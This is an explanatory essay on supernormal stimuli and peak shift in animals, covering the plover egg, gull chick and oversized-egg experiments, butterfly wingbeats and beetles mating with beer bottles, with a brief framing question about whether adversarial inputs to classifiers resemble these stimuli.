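# Supernormal stimuli and peak shift: why animals prefer exaggerated signals, and how far adversarial inputs resemble them

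## What a supernormal stimulus is, and three explanations of it

A supernormal stimulus is an object that draws a stronger response than the natural object an animal normally responds to. The ringed plover, a small shorebird, lays light brown eggs with dark brown speckles. In 1937, Koehler and Zagarus gave plovers artificial eggs alongside normal ones, and the birds preferred artificial eggs with black speckles on a white background (Ghirlanda and Enquist, *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, 1999).

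Biologists have since reported such objects for birds, fish, frogs, insects and humans, in brooding, feeding and courtship. The effect is puzzling because most alterations of a familiar object weaken the response to it. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, defines a response as supernormal when altering the natural object makes the response stronger instead of weaker.

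### Key stimuli and the origin of the term

The term comes from ethology, the branch of zoology that studies behaviour as a product of evolution, and from the group around the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen. Ross-Smith credits it to a 1950 paper by Tinbergen and Perdeck on herring gull chicks and to a book Tinbergen published in 1953. Tinbergen's 1951 textbook, *The Study of Instinct*, already had a section on "supernormal" stimuli. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives, the textbook grew out of lectures he gave in 1947, so the idea probably dates from the late 1940s. The effect had already been observed in plovers before it had this name.

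Tinbergen and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz held that only a few features of a situation trigger an inborn behaviour, and that the rest make no difference even when the animal senses them. Lorenz called the triggering features "key stimuli", while Tinbergen preferred "sign stimuli". In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), Tinbergen proposed that each reaction has its own nervous mechanism, the innate releasing mechanism, which responds only to that reaction's key stimuli.

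Much of his evidence came from the three-spined stickleback. A female ready to spawn will follow a crude model if its underside is red. Once she is in the nest, colour no longer matters. She lays her eggs when the male prods her with a trembling motion, and prodding her the same way with a glass rod works just as well. Male grayling butterflies chase paper dummies of any colour equally readily, yet they prefer yellow and blue when looking for flowers. This shows that they can tell colours apart but don't use colour when choosing what to chase.

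The effects of key stimuli also add together. A male grayling butterfly rarely chases a pale dummy that glides past, but darkening the dummy or making it flutter increases the number of chases, and either change works about as well. Seitz had found the same pattern in a cichlid fish, and Tinbergen called it the rule of heterogeneous summation. Supernormal stimuli could follow from this rule. If the response grows with the total, a dummy that supplies more than the natural object will draw a stronger response. But the rule does not explain why the response keeps growing past the natural value, which is what an account of supernormal stimuli needs to explain.

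Not every exaggeration strengthens an animal's response. A model stickleback with a red back provokes much less fighting than one with a red belly. Nestling thrushes gape at the part of a dummy that resembles a head, and they judge the head by its size relative to the body. When the body was 4 cm, they favoured a 1 cm head over a 3 cm head, but when it was 8 cm, they favoured the 3 cm head. An experimenter therefore has to identify the key stimulus, which may be a proportion or a position, before exaggerating it.

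### Exaggeration, crude dummies and mistaken identity

Writers on the subject often run together three results that need separate treatment.

Plovers chose the white egg over real eggs. It exaggerates a real egg's pattern of dark speckles on a pale background by increasing the contrast between them.

In David Lack's experiment, a robin that held a territory attacked a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete mounted young robin with a brown breast. This shows that red feathers are enough to provoke an attack, but the tuft can't be called supernormal without evidence that it provokes more aggression than a live rival. Even a dummy that draws a stronger response than a real animal may not be supernormal. Male sticklebacks always courted a rough model with a swollen belly and took little notice of a real, dead stickleback with a flat one, but the model needs to be compared with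 a live female full of eggs. Tinbergen made it a rule that anyone who compares two dummies must also test the more effective one against the live animal.

Another explanation is mistaken identity, in which the animal gives its usual response to the wrong target. Experimenters overfed live male sticklebacks until their bellies bulged, and other males courted them. Mistaken identity may also partly explain why gull chicks peck so hard at a striped red rod, if they take it for food rather than a bill. In that case, it would be a mistake to assume that the rod exaggerates a feature of the parent's head.

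Measuring a "stronger response" also takes care. A highly motivated animal reacts to good and bad dummies alike, so its behaviour reveals little about either. Tinbergen cites a captive robin that mated with a dead companion. Choice tests can also mislead, because an animal often reacts to whichever dummy it sees first. When Tinbergen's group offered female graylings a mixed crowd of normal males and males without scent organs, the females accepted both equally often. When the group presented the two kinds in turn, the normal males did much better. Apparently, in the mixed crowd, the scent of a normal male excited the female and made her more likely to accept a scentless male nearby.

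### Recognition outside the training range

Any rule for recognising things also gives an answer for things that didn't shape it. A plover that sees a white egg must respond somehow, even if only by ignoring it. The training range of a recognition system is the set of inputs on which learning or natural selection shaped it. For a plover's brooding behaviour, this is roughly the eggs that plovers and their ancestors sat on and the ground around them. Errors within this range had consequences, since a bird that neglected its eggs left fewer chicks, but nothing corrected the rule for inputs outside it.

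Upbringing can change which objects an animal responds to. Seitz raised a male cichlid in isolation, and it courted objects as simple as a silvery ball. Males raised among their own species courted no dummies, however accurate. Experience had made their inborn rule for courtship more selective, but their rule for fighting remained as crude as the isolated male's.

A generalization gradient is a curve showing how strongly an animal responds to stimuli that differ by degrees from a familiar one. The usual experiment begins with discrimination training, in which the animal earns a reward for responding to one stimulus (S+) and either nothing or a punishment for responding to another (S−). Jenkins and Harrison (1960), whose data Ghirlanda and Enquist reproduce, trained pigeons with a 1,000-hertz tone as S+ and silence as S−. The birds responded most to tones at or near the trained pitch and less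 to tones further from it in either direction, until the most distant tones drew no more response than silence.

Responses to loudness follow a different pattern. Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975) rewarded one group of rats for responding to a noise of 78 decibels and not to one of 87, and reversed the two for a second group. In both groups the response rose from the unrewarded loudness towards the rewarded one, and in experiments of this type it often keeps rising beyond S+. Loudness is an intensity dimension, along which stimuli differ in how strongly they excite the senses. Pitch and the wavelength of light are rearrangement dimensions, because a change along them excites different receptors by about the same total amount. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from insects to humans and found two shapes of curve throughout, for inherited as well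 as learned responses. On intensity dimensions some new stimuli drew a considerably stronger response than the familiar one, whereas on rearrangement dimensions the response peaked close to the familiar stimulus and was only slightly stronger there.

These curves show that an animal's response to a new object depends on more than the object's similarity to a known one. Ghirlanda and Enquist point out in their 1999 paper that nothing can be more similar to S+ than S+ itself. If responses were proportional to similarity, every departure from S+ would weaken the response, but supernormal stimuli strengthen it. Receiver bias is the general name for the tendency of a receiver (the animal that perceives a signal and responds to it) to respond more to some unfamiliar stimuli than to familiar ones, whatever the cause.

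### Three explanations

**Discrimination shifts the preference.** After training with S+ and S− on the same scale, animals often respond most to a stimulus beyond S+, on the side away from S−. Psychologists call this peak shift. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes it as a directional but limited preference for, or avoidance of, unusual stimuli. Ghirlanda and Enquist apply the idea to inherited responses, which are shaped by natural selection instead of a trainer. For the plover, the egg is S+ and the bare sand is S−. A real egg has some patches lighter than the sand and some darker, so an egg with whiter pale patches and blacker speckles differs from the sand in the same ways, but to a greater degree.

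In this account, the preference depends on where S− lies relative to S+. If an experimenter moves S− to the other side of S+, the preference should change sides. If no S− lies on the scale, as when a tone alternates with silence, the preferred stimulus should stay at S+ on a rearrangement dimension. For the plovers, Ghirlanda and Enquist predict that the birds should prefer a normal egg to a plain one close to the colour of the ground, and the plain one to a dark egg with light speckles. Koehler and Zagarus did not try those dummies, so Ghirlanda and Enquist call their reading of the case provisional.

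**Any recognition system has untested preferences.** According to Ross-Smith's summary, Arak and Enquist argued in 1993 that receiver biases are a by-product of selection on sensory systems. A species meets relatively few kinds of stimulus as it evolves, and selection shapes its responses to those. Some of the countless others will happen to excite the system more strongly, but the preference stays hidden until the animal meets one of them. Arak and Enquist supported the argument with simple artificial neural networks, which developed such biases although nobody had selected for them. On this account, the plover's preference for white eggs would be a side effect of whatever wiring was good enough to find brown ones, and would not itself have been selected for.

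This account would be supported by a preference that neither an S− nor any past benefit would have predicted, especially one for a feature that the natural object lacks altogether. Rowe and Skelhorn, whom Ross-Smith cites, hold that peak shift can only modify existing traits, so a preference for a wholly new feature would also count against the first explanation. Different hidden preferences in related species, or in networks with the same training, would be further support, since biases that arise by accident need not recur. The account's weakness is that it can accommodate almost any result that the other explanations leave unexplained. To be more useful, it has to predict where biases will appear and how often.

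**Preferring exaggerated signals was harmless or beneficial to the receiver.** On this view, the preference was not an error in the conditions under which it evolved. Suppose that, among the objects plovers found in their nests, those with more contrast were always eggs at least as worth brooding. A bird that favoured contrast without limit would have lost nothing, because there were no white dummy eggs to mislead it. In some versions, the preference was useful in a different activity, such as feeding. Females of several fish species prefer red mates, even in some species whose males are not red. One explanation is that red marks food rich in carotenoids, pigments that animals need but cannot make themselves. Baddeley, Osorio and Jones make the related point in *Generalization of color by chickens* that it may help an animal to generalize flexibly, because colour varies with pigment, gloss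 or lighting, and these causes matter to the animal in different ways.

If this explanation is right, animals should prefer exaggeration in the direction that benefited their ancestors. Birds should prefer bigger eggs if bigger eggs hatched more successfully, whether or not the birds ever had to distinguish eggs from smaller objects. The preference should also weaken where exaggeration was harmful, such as in a population where an unusually large egg usually came from a parasitic bird.

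The three explanations are partly compatible. Peak shift is a process, and a benefit is a reason why selection might favour or tolerate its outcome, so both could explain the same preference. The sharper disagreement is between hidden preferences and beneficial ones, over whether selection ever acted on the preference, or on the exaggerated end of the scale at all. This is hard to tell from the behaviour of living birds, because a plover that prefers white eggs by accident and one that prefers them because contrast was once beneficial will make the same choice in a test with two eggs.

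### The question about adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is designed to make a trained classifier give a wrong or unwarranted answer. A trained classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into categories. The input may be a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice, or a pattern in which a person can't recognize anything.

A classifier is also trained on a limited range of inputs, and it gives answers just as readily outside that range. An adversarial input may exploit the same property of recognition that leads a plover to prefer the white egg, or the two cases may have little in common beyond a wrong response to an unfamiliar object.

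## Gull chicks and model beaks

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. A hungry chick pecks at the patch, and the parent responds by bringing up half-digested food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that newly hatched chicks peck even more at a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, although the rod looks nothing like a gull.

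### From stuffed heads to a striped rod

The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had already tested the patch in 1937. By Tinbergen's account, Goethe showed four chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one whose patch he had painted yellow to match the rest of the bill. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head, and two chicks from an incubator showed the same preference. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and red rubber soles. Tinbergen wanted to know whether the patch had to be red and whether it would still work at the base of the bill.

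Tinbergen and Perdeck took herring gull chicks from the nest soon after their down had dried. They held painted models of an adult's head in front of each chick, imitated the drawn-out "mew" call that parents make when feeding their young, and counted the pecks. They made small changes to the head or bill from one model to the next.

The chicks' pecking depended on the colour of the patch and its contrast with the bill. Chicks also pecked more at a bill that was longer and narrower than a real one. In this and later studies, gull chicks responded best to upright objects that moved at eye level. Tinbergen and Perdeck also described a "supernormal spot", a red spot with a red ring around it, which they painted on a plain piece of card. The rod, which was red and narrow and had no head, was the most effective thing they tried. They thought that its white rings worked by adding contrast. They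 did not test statistically whether its lead over the head could be due to chance.

Later accounts have often overstated the importance of the red patch. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, a biology textbook page, presents the patch as necessary for pecking, but Goethe's chicks pecked at a head without one. Decades later, Ross-Smith tested nine incubator-hatched chicks of a related species, the lesser black-backed gull. They pecked at a cardboard head with no patch about as often as at the complete head.

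Nine chicks is a small sample, and other results show that the spot has an effect. In another of her experiments, a spot with a ring around it drew 18.5 pecks in half a minute, a small spot drew 15.8, and a blurred one drew 14.4. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* also reports that differences in spot size within the natural range strongly affected how much chicks begged. The spot appears to increase pecking and give it a target, but chicks will peck without it.

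The effect of bill shape also varies between species. Hailman (1962), in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, adapted the method for laughing gulls, whose bills have no markings. A long thin bill had no clear advantage with these chicks. They pecked most at rods 9 mm across, two or three times the thickness that works best for lesser black-backed gull chicks.

### The corrected figures for red and black

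Tinbergen showed gull chicks a series of yellow-billed model heads with patches of different colours. In the figures he published in Dutch in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, but the experiment became a standard example of an inborn preference for red.

Tinbergen later blamed his procedure. He had shown the red-patched head more often than any of the others, and chicks lose interest in a model they see repeatedly. He therefore adjusted the figures, which put red ahead. According to the news story on Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he derived the correction from a separate test in which he showed red and black equally often. But he never repeated the full experiment with every colour shown equally often. He left the correction out of his 1951 and 1953 books, and in later accounts he described an experiment with equal showings as though he had carried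 it out.

The discrepancy came to light because Tinbergen left his original data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. They ended up with Carel ten Cate, a Leiden biologist. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, suspects they came in a set of drawers from Tinbergen's old office. In a 2009 essay, ten Cate compared the data with Tinbergen's successive accounts. He told the reporter in the story on Blipfoto that no single revision was large, but "a lot of small steps make a big one".

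Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, made replicas of the models and ran two experiments. The first followed the original procedure, showing red more often than the other colours, and red again did not draw the most pecks. In the second, they showed all the models equally often, and red drew the most pecks while the order of the other models did not change. The chicks' interest in the red model had also fallen disproportionately in the first experiment, as Tinbergen's explanation required.

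The replication therefore supports his diagnosis, and ten Cate and colleagues found that his corrected figures matched their own results reasonably well. But they were the first to run the experiment he described, so the replication does not support his account of how he got those figures.

These figures concern patches on an otherwise ordinary head, so the case for the rod doesn't rest on them. But any test of this kind can have the same problem, because a model that appears too often will seem less attractive than it is. Another weakness affects all of Tinbergen and Perdeck's results, including those for the rod. The chicks had already seen their parents, who may have fed them, and gull chicks learn quickly. Ross-Smith cites a black-headed gull chick raised by kittiwakes, a different kind of gull, which had the pecking preferences of a kittiwake chick by its third day. To show that a preference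 is inborn, an experimenter needs chicks that have never seen a gull.

### Taking the rod apart

Ross-Smith obtained such chicks by collecting eggs that had begun to crack on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, and hatching them in an incubator. In each trial she placed a chick in a round tub lined with plain cloth, held a model about 2 cm in front of it, tip downwards, and swung the model gently from side to side. She counted pecks for 30 seconds from the first peck. Each chick saw each type of model once, in random order, with breaks of about 20 minutes between trials. She made six copies of every model so that a quirk in one copy could not determine the result.

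Her rod was 3 mm thick with three white stripes, and she compared it with a flat cardboard head in profile. In an earlier test with 20 chicks from nests, a cardboard head had drawn 17.3 pecks and the head of a recently dead gull 17.1. The card is therefore a reasonable substitute for a real head, although she did not compare the rod with a real head directly.

Her experiment 4.1 tested 31 incubator-hatched chicks, all less than two days old. They pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times and the head 17.1 times. This 27% difference was far too large to attribute to chance, and it was larger among the older chicks.

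She then tested which features of the rod were responsible. The rod differs from a gull's bill in four ways: it is striped, mostly red, longer and thinner. In experiment 4.2c she gave a cardboard head one of these features at a time. In experiment 4.2d she gave it three of the four, leaving out a different one each time. Each experiment used 22 chicks and included the plain head and the rod for comparison.

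| Feature | Pecks at a head with only this feature | Pecks at a head with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Three white stripes | 17.09 | 14.05 |
| Red bill | 13.94 | 17.64 |
| Long bill | 11.05 | 18.86 |
| Thin bill | 10.50 | 22.27 |
| *For comparison: plain head* | 10.41 | 20.09 |
| *For comparison: rod* | 20.91 | 21.95 |

The stripes had the greatest effect. Adding them to a plain head raised the average by more than six pecks, and they were the only feature that had a statistically reliable effect when added alone. In the second experiment, the model without stripes was the least attractive. Red had the second-greatest effect in both experiments. Length and thinness made almost no difference when added alone, which fits Hailman's result for bill shape in laughing gulls.

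These figures also test the rule of heterogeneous summation, that the effects of separate key stimuli add up. Other researchers had found that in laughing gulls and American herring gulls, the responses to separate features of a natural bill add up to the response to a complete head. Ross-Smith found the same for the exaggerated features. Their separate gains total 10.95 pecks, and the rod's lead over the plain head in that experiment was 10.50. The match is close, but nearly all of the total comes from stripes and red, and the gain for red could have been chance.

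She concluded that the rule did not work in reverse when she took features away in experiment 4.2d. Pecking at all the models in that experiment was high, close to the level for the rod in her other experiments, so she inferred that a few of the rod's features are enough to bring chicks near their maximum response. The results can also be read another way. Adding the gains from experiment 4.2c to the score for that experiment's plain head predicts 14.7 pecks for the model without stripes, 17.8 without red, 20.7 without extra length and 21.3 without thinness. All four predictions are within two pecks of the observed scores. The plain head doesn't fit, because its score almost doubled between the two experiments.

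Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks pecked more at all the models in experiment 4.2d because so many of them were attractive. That would explain the plain head's higher score, but it should also have raised the score of the model without stripes, which matched what simple addition would predict. The two experiments used different chicks on different days, which may explain the difference. Whatever its cause, the difference affects how the rod's advantage should be reported, because the rod drew between 21 and 22 pecks in all three experiments, while the plain head drew anything from 10 to 20. The rod was therefore twice as attractive as the head in one experiment, 27% more attractive in another, and not reliably better in the third.

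More exaggeration did not always increase pecking. Ross-Smith made rods of seven thicknesses from painted knitting needles and tried them on 54 chicks from nests. The chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 mm thick and less at the thinnest and thickest rods. Stripes 2 to 3 mm wide worked best, and stripes along the whole length had no consistent advantage over three near the tip. When she offered ten chicks a striped and an unstriped strip of red card side by side, they pecked almost entirely at the striped one. With 3 mm stripes, they averaged 16.3 pecks at the striped strip and 1.4 at the unstriped one.

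### Parent, food or accident

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod resembled a parent's bill seen from below. To a newly hatched chick crouching beneath its parent, the bill would look narrow and its red patch would look like a long, thin mark. On this view, the preference helps the chick get its first meal, and the rod exaggerates the features the chick is ready to respond to.

Ross-Smith tested this by including a cardboard model of the underside of the head in experiment 4.1. If Tinbergen and Perdeck were right, the underside should have drawn more pecks than the profile. It drew slightly fewer, 16.2 compared with 17.1, and the difference was not statistically significant. Chicks did aim better at the underside, which gives Tinbergen and Perdeck some support. They missed the spot with 11% of their pecks at the underside and 19% at the profile, where the misses were often pecks at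 the eye.

Other evidence counts against the view-from-below explanation. It doesn't explain why the white stripes are the most effective part of the rod, since no gull has white stripes on its bill. Chicks of black-headed, laughing and ring-billed gulls also respond supernormally, although their parents have no red spot that could look like a thin mark from below. If the preference served only the first meal, it should fade afterwards, but the chicks' preference for the rod grew over their first two days.

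Ross-Smith favours a different explanation, that chicks peck at the rod because it looks like food. Adult gulls eat almost anything, but in the first week after hatching they bring their chicks more soft food, such as worms and small fish. Siblings compete for each delivery, so a chick that recognizes a worm at once will eat more. On Flat Holm, parents often feed very young chicks ragworms, which are reddish and segmented. A thin red rod with pale rings looks a little like one.

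The best behavioural evidence for this idea comes from an earlier experiment, published by Conover and Miller in 1981. Chicks usually peep when they beg from a parent. In the experiment, they peeped when they saw model heads but were nearly silent in front of rods, even though they pecked at the rods vigorously. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rods for food. The result is good evidence that chicks do not treat a rod as a parent, but weaker evidence that they treat it as food, because pecking and peeping may depend on different key stimuli, and a rod might supply only those for pecking.

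Ross-Smith also found that chicks given a choice of foods preferred items that shared the rod's stripes, red colour or thinness. This makes the food hypothesis more plausible, but it does not show which preference came first. A chick with a general attraction to stripes would choose striped food even if the attraction had not evolved for feeding. Thinness also fits the hypothesis poorly, because it influenced the choice of food but made almost no difference when she added it to a model head.

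The number of stripes raises a similar difficulty. A worm has far more than three segments, yet chicks were as attracted to three stripes as to many. Ross-Smith replies that parents regurgitate food in a tangled mass, where only a few segments of each worm may be visible, so chicks might need only a few stripes to recognize one. This is possible, but she proposed it after seeing the result.

If chicks mistake the rod for food, it could still be a supernormal stimulus, but the right natural comparison would be a worm. Nobody in this line of work has shown that naive chicks peck more at the rod than at a real ragworm. The standard comparison with a gull's head can't show whether the rod is supernormal, because it may compare an imitation of food with an imitation of a parent.

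The remaining explanation is that the preference has no function and is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system detects bills. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran takes this view and uses the rod in a theory of art. If so, the attraction to white stripes would be a hidden preference that no natural bill had revealed, which fits the finding that chicks respond to stripes although gulls' bills lack them. The explanation also fits the finding that laughing gull chicks pecked at the red spot on models of an American herring gull's bill, though their own parents have no spot.

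But both findings also fit the food hypothesis, since a chick that looks for small red or striped food would also be drawn to markings on a bill. The by-product account does not predict which features should attract chicks, so none of the experiments could have refuted it. Ross-Smith accepts that her results cannot rule it out.

Her incubator-hatched chicks preferred a striped red rod to a model of a gull's head in most of the tests that compared the two. Nobody had trained them and they had never seen a gull, so the preference can't have come from learning to tell one stimulus from another. Researchers still disagree about whether the chicks inherited it because it helped earlier chicks find food or because nothing in a gull's life had ever selected against it.

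## Oversized eggs, fast-flapping wings and beer bottles

It is unclear what a gull chick takes a striped rod to be. Experiments with eggs are easier to interpret, because a bird that rolls a dummy into its nest and sits on it is treating it as an egg, and the experimenter can place a real egg beside the dummy for comparison.

Koehler and Zagarus did this with their plovers, which chose eggs with black speckles on white over their own. Another early demonstration used oystercatchers, shorebirds that usually lay about three eggs. In *The Study of Instinct*, Tinbergen reported that when they were offered their own egg, a herring gull's egg and a dummy twice as long as the gull's egg, they usually chose the dummy, although it was far too big for them to cover. They also preferred a clutch of five eggs to one of three.

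These choices show the direction of a preference, but not how much larger an egg has to be before a bird prefers it, or whether the wrong colour would cancel the advantage. A research group at Groningen in the Netherlands, led by Gerard Baerends and R. H. Drent, measured this in herring gulls. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté*, counts twelve breeding seasons of work between 1951 and 1974. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen, decorated about 200 dummy eggs, some square or gigantic, and he and his students took them to a colony on the island of Terschelling.

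### Turning a bias into a scale

A gull that finds an egg just outside its nest will usually roll it back in with its bill. If an experimenter places two dummy eggs on the rim of the nest, the gull has to take one first. It may choose that egg because it prefers it, or simply because it prefers that side of the nest.

Gulls form habits of this kind quickly. Noble and Lehrman (1940), in *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull*, gave a gull in New Jersey a deep nest and a shallow one with identical eggs. It sat on the shallow nest, seemed unsettled, and moved to the deep one after ten minutes. When they swapped the nests, the gull returned to where the deep nest had been, sat on the shallow one now there, and moved after about ten seconds. It did the same each time they repeated the test.

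To correct for this, they swapped the positions after every choice. Swapping keeps the experimenter from mistaking a habit for a preference, but it can also hide a real preference. A gull that strongly favours the left side and slightly favours green eggs will take whichever egg is on the left, both before and after the swap. It therefore chooses each egg once, and the experimenter records no preference.

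The Groningen group measured the bias and made use of it. This is called titration, after the chemist's method of adding a known solution until a reaction tips over. In outline, it works like this:

1. Place two identical dummies on the rim and see which side the gull favours.
2. Put a larger dummy on the other side, and increase the difference in size until the gull takes the larger one. The difference needed is the strength of the bias, expressed in egg size.
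3. Put the dummy under test on the favoured side, with standard eggs of increasing size opposite it. Find the smallest standard egg that beats it.
4. Move the test dummy to the unfavoured side and find the largest standard egg that it can still beat.

The dummy's value lies midway between the two standard eggs. To see why, write *v* for the attractiveness of an egg and *b* for the advantage of being on the favoured side. At the tipping point in step 3, *v*(large standard) = *v*(test) + *b*. In step 4, *v*(test) = *v*(small standard) + *b*. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias:

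*v*(test) = ½ [*v*(large standard) + *v*(small standard)]

The result gives how strong a preference is as a difference in egg size. For example, a gull might find a green egg of normal size as attractive as a brown one a quarter larger. The experimenter can then compare the effects of colour and shape on one scale. Each gull is also compared with itself, which matters if some birds have a stronger bias than others.

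The arithmetic assumes that the favoured side adds the same amount whatever the eggs, and that larger standard eggs are always more attractive, which may not hold for very large eggs. The method is also difficult in practice because the tester chooses each pair based on the gull's last choice, which the group compared to playing chess with the gulls. Delius (1984), reviewing *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, the monograph that contains the results, accepted the group's case for testing in sequence rather than screening large numbers of birds. But he complained that they never explained the rules for choosing pairs well enough for anyone to repeat the procedure easily, and the published test records suggested to him that many of the pairings were arbitrary.

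### What made an egg attractive

The group tested dummy eggs from half to twice the normal length, the largest having eight times the normal volume. Across this range, the gulls were more likely to retrieve a dummy the larger it was. Delius also describes a second, weaker preference for normal-sized eggs. After watching the gulls' behaviour, the group attributed this to fear of the larger dummies.

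*Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull*, a study of how a related species clears broken shells from its nest, makes that plausible. It reports that very large dummies frightened the birds and interfered with the response. If fear holds a gull back, the retrieval scores understate the attraction of a large egg, because they reflect both the gull's attraction to the egg and its avoidance of a strange object. Retrieval and attraction may therefore level off at different sizes.

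Shape mattered less than one might expect. Dummies that were longer or broader than a normal egg did slightly worse, unless they were big enough to make up for it. Cylinders and prisms did even worse, but gulls still rolled them in and sat on them.

Colour had a stronger effect. The gulls preferred green, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red. Brown was the closest to the usual background colour of their own eggs, and blue matched a rare natural variety, so the order doesn't follow familiarity. The least attractive colours caused some gulls to abandon incubation. Noble and Lehrman had likewise found that red disturbed laughing gulls the most, and blue much less. Nobody in the Groningen work matched the paints to the colour scales used for describing real eggs, so it is hard to say how far the favoured green lay from the greenest natural egg.

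The gulls also preferred dummies with a lighter background and darker, smaller and more numerous speckles. The plovers' white egg had dark speckles on a pale background too, which makes that older result more credible. If the wrong colour could stop the gulls incubating, the University of Groningen can't be right to claim on its museum page that they cared little about dots and not at all about colour.

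When the group varied several features together, the effects appeared to add up, as Tinbergen's rule of heterogeneous summation predicts. They then combined the most effective features in a green dummy egg with dense, dark speckles and normal proportions, but one and a half times the normal size. It was clearly more attractive than a real egg. Many reports of supernormal stimuli lack this comparison with the real object.

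The result is more impressive than it may seem, because artificial eggs start at a disadvantage. The group's standard dummies, made to resemble natural eggs, were less effective than real ones, and Delius found no adequate explanation for this in the monograph. Noble and Lehrman had the same problem with plaster eggs that closely copied the colour and pattern of laughing gulls' eggs. The gulls chose normal eggs in all six tests. Noble and Lehrman suspected a difference in colour or texture that they had failed to control, or possibly smell. The exaggerated features of the Groningen dummies more than compensated for whatever the dummies lacked.

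Experience also changed what the gulls preferred. After experimenters made gulls incubate unusual dummies, the birds tended to retrieve dummies of the same kind, unless this went against a strong existing preference. Similarly, in a pilot test from the study of black-headed gulls, birds that had incubated black eggs responded better to black shells.

Adult gulls in a colony usually have plenty of experience with ordinary eggs. If familiarity were the main influence, they would have favoured brown eggs of normal size over large green ones. Familiarity therefore can't explain the supernormal effect and probably reduced it. The preference was not necessarily inborn, since wild adults have had years to learn what is and isn't an egg. This means the training range of a gull's egg recognition continues to grow during its life.

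Delius was surprised that such arbitrary preferences were so definite. Herring gulls, unlike some other species, are under little pressure to recognize their own eggs precisely, which might explain why their preferences drifted away from the natural egg, but not why they drifted towards green. The preferences were also largely specific to incubation, so they were not simply a general liking for large, green or speckled things.

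### Butterflies that prefer impossible wingbeats

The silver-washed fritillary is an orange woodland butterfly with black markings. Males search for mates by patrolling clearings and flying at other butterflies. In 1958 Magnus published, in German, a long series of experiments on what attracts them. Freeman (1998) summarized the findings in English in *Butterflies as Signal Receivers*.

Magnus mounted models on a rotating arm outdoors and recorded the approaches of wild males. Orange models attracted the most males, with a smaller peak in the blue. Larger models attracted more males than smaller ones, while shape made no important difference. Males preferred a model that travelled in a straight line to one that bobbed up and down like a feeding butterfly. A model with no black markings attracted as many males as one with the normal female pattern, but models with heavier, coarser markings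 were less attractive. Magnus thought that males can't make out the pattern from a distance and respond to the overall colour.

He then made the models flutter at different speeds. Males always preferred the faster flutter, up to the machine's maximum of 40 cycles per second. To test higher speeds, he built a second device that spun the model around its axis of symmetry. The attraction kept increasing up to 50 revolutions per second, and above that the males lost interest. If the model was flat, it showed its broad side twice in each turn, so 50 revolutions per second would have produced about 100 flashes per second.

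Freeman does not give the wingbeat rate of a real female, but butterflies of this size generally beat their wings around ten times a second. On that estimate, the males preferred a rate several times faster than any female could reach. The males were wild and could have learned from earlier encounters that females are orange, but they can't have met a female that fluttered 40 times a second.

Magnus assumed that the butterfly's eye set the upper limit. Above a certain rate, called the flicker fusion frequency, a flickering light looks constant, so a model spinning faster than this would become a steady blur and no longer seem to flutter. The idea fits the sudden loss of interest. It would also explain why skippers, another family of butterflies, kept approaching models that spun much faster, if their eyes have a higher fusion frequency. But Magnus did not measure the fusion frequency of the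 fritillary's eye. Freeman later recorded electrical signals from fritillary retinas to investigate colour, and the same technique with flickering light could show whether Magnus was right.

More males may approach a faster flutter because it is easier to notice, even if they don't find it more attractive. Magnus counted approaches, which depend on both noticeability and attractiveness. He also compared the models only with each other. Showing that the fast model is supernormal in the strict sense would require testing it against a live female, with her scent kept out of the comparison.

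Male common green bottle flies do not share this preference for speed. *How flies are flirting on the fly* (Eichorn, Hrabar and colleagues, 2017) reports that the species' wings reflect one flash of sunlight per beat. Young females in flight flash about 178 times a second, young males 212, old females 235 and old males 266. The researchers put pairs of black spheres in cages of males, one with a steady light and the other with a pulsing one. At 178 pulses per second, the pulsing sphere received an average of 70 landings and the steady one 16. At 250 pulses per second, the averages were 38 and 19, while pulses at 290 or 110 did no better than a steady light.

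The flies' preference therefore peaked near the natural rate. Limited eyesight does not explain this, at least at 250 pulses per second, since the males could still tell that light from a steady one. A likelier reason is that faster flashes come from old females and rival males, so a male that chased the fastest flash would waste his time. But Eichorn and colleagues tested no rate between 110 and 178, so the males might have responded even more strongly to a flash slightly slower than a young female's.

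### Beetles on beer bottles

The most famous example comes from a two-page note by the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz. In September 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, they saw a large brown jewel beetle trying to mate with a discarded beer bottle. The beetle belonged to the genus *Julodimorpha*, in which the males fly and the larger females cannot. The bottle was a "stubby", a squat brown type with rows of small bumps in the glass near its base.

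In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz report finding three more stubbies nearby, two with males on them, and then setting out four on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes the result: two of the four attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and six males mounted the stubbies "in total". It isn't clear whether the six include the first three males, so the account is based on between six and nine beetles.

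The males stayed on the bottles until the entomologists removed them. Ants attacked one male and bit his exposed genitals, and a dead male covered in ants lay about an inch from his bottle.

A wine bottle of a different shade of brown attracted no beetles. Crew writes in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that the males also ignored stubbies that still had beer in them. This is doubtful, because the entomologists used litter from beside the highway, according to their correction at the end of Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*, and Van Den Berg (2021) describes the first bottle as empty in *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*.

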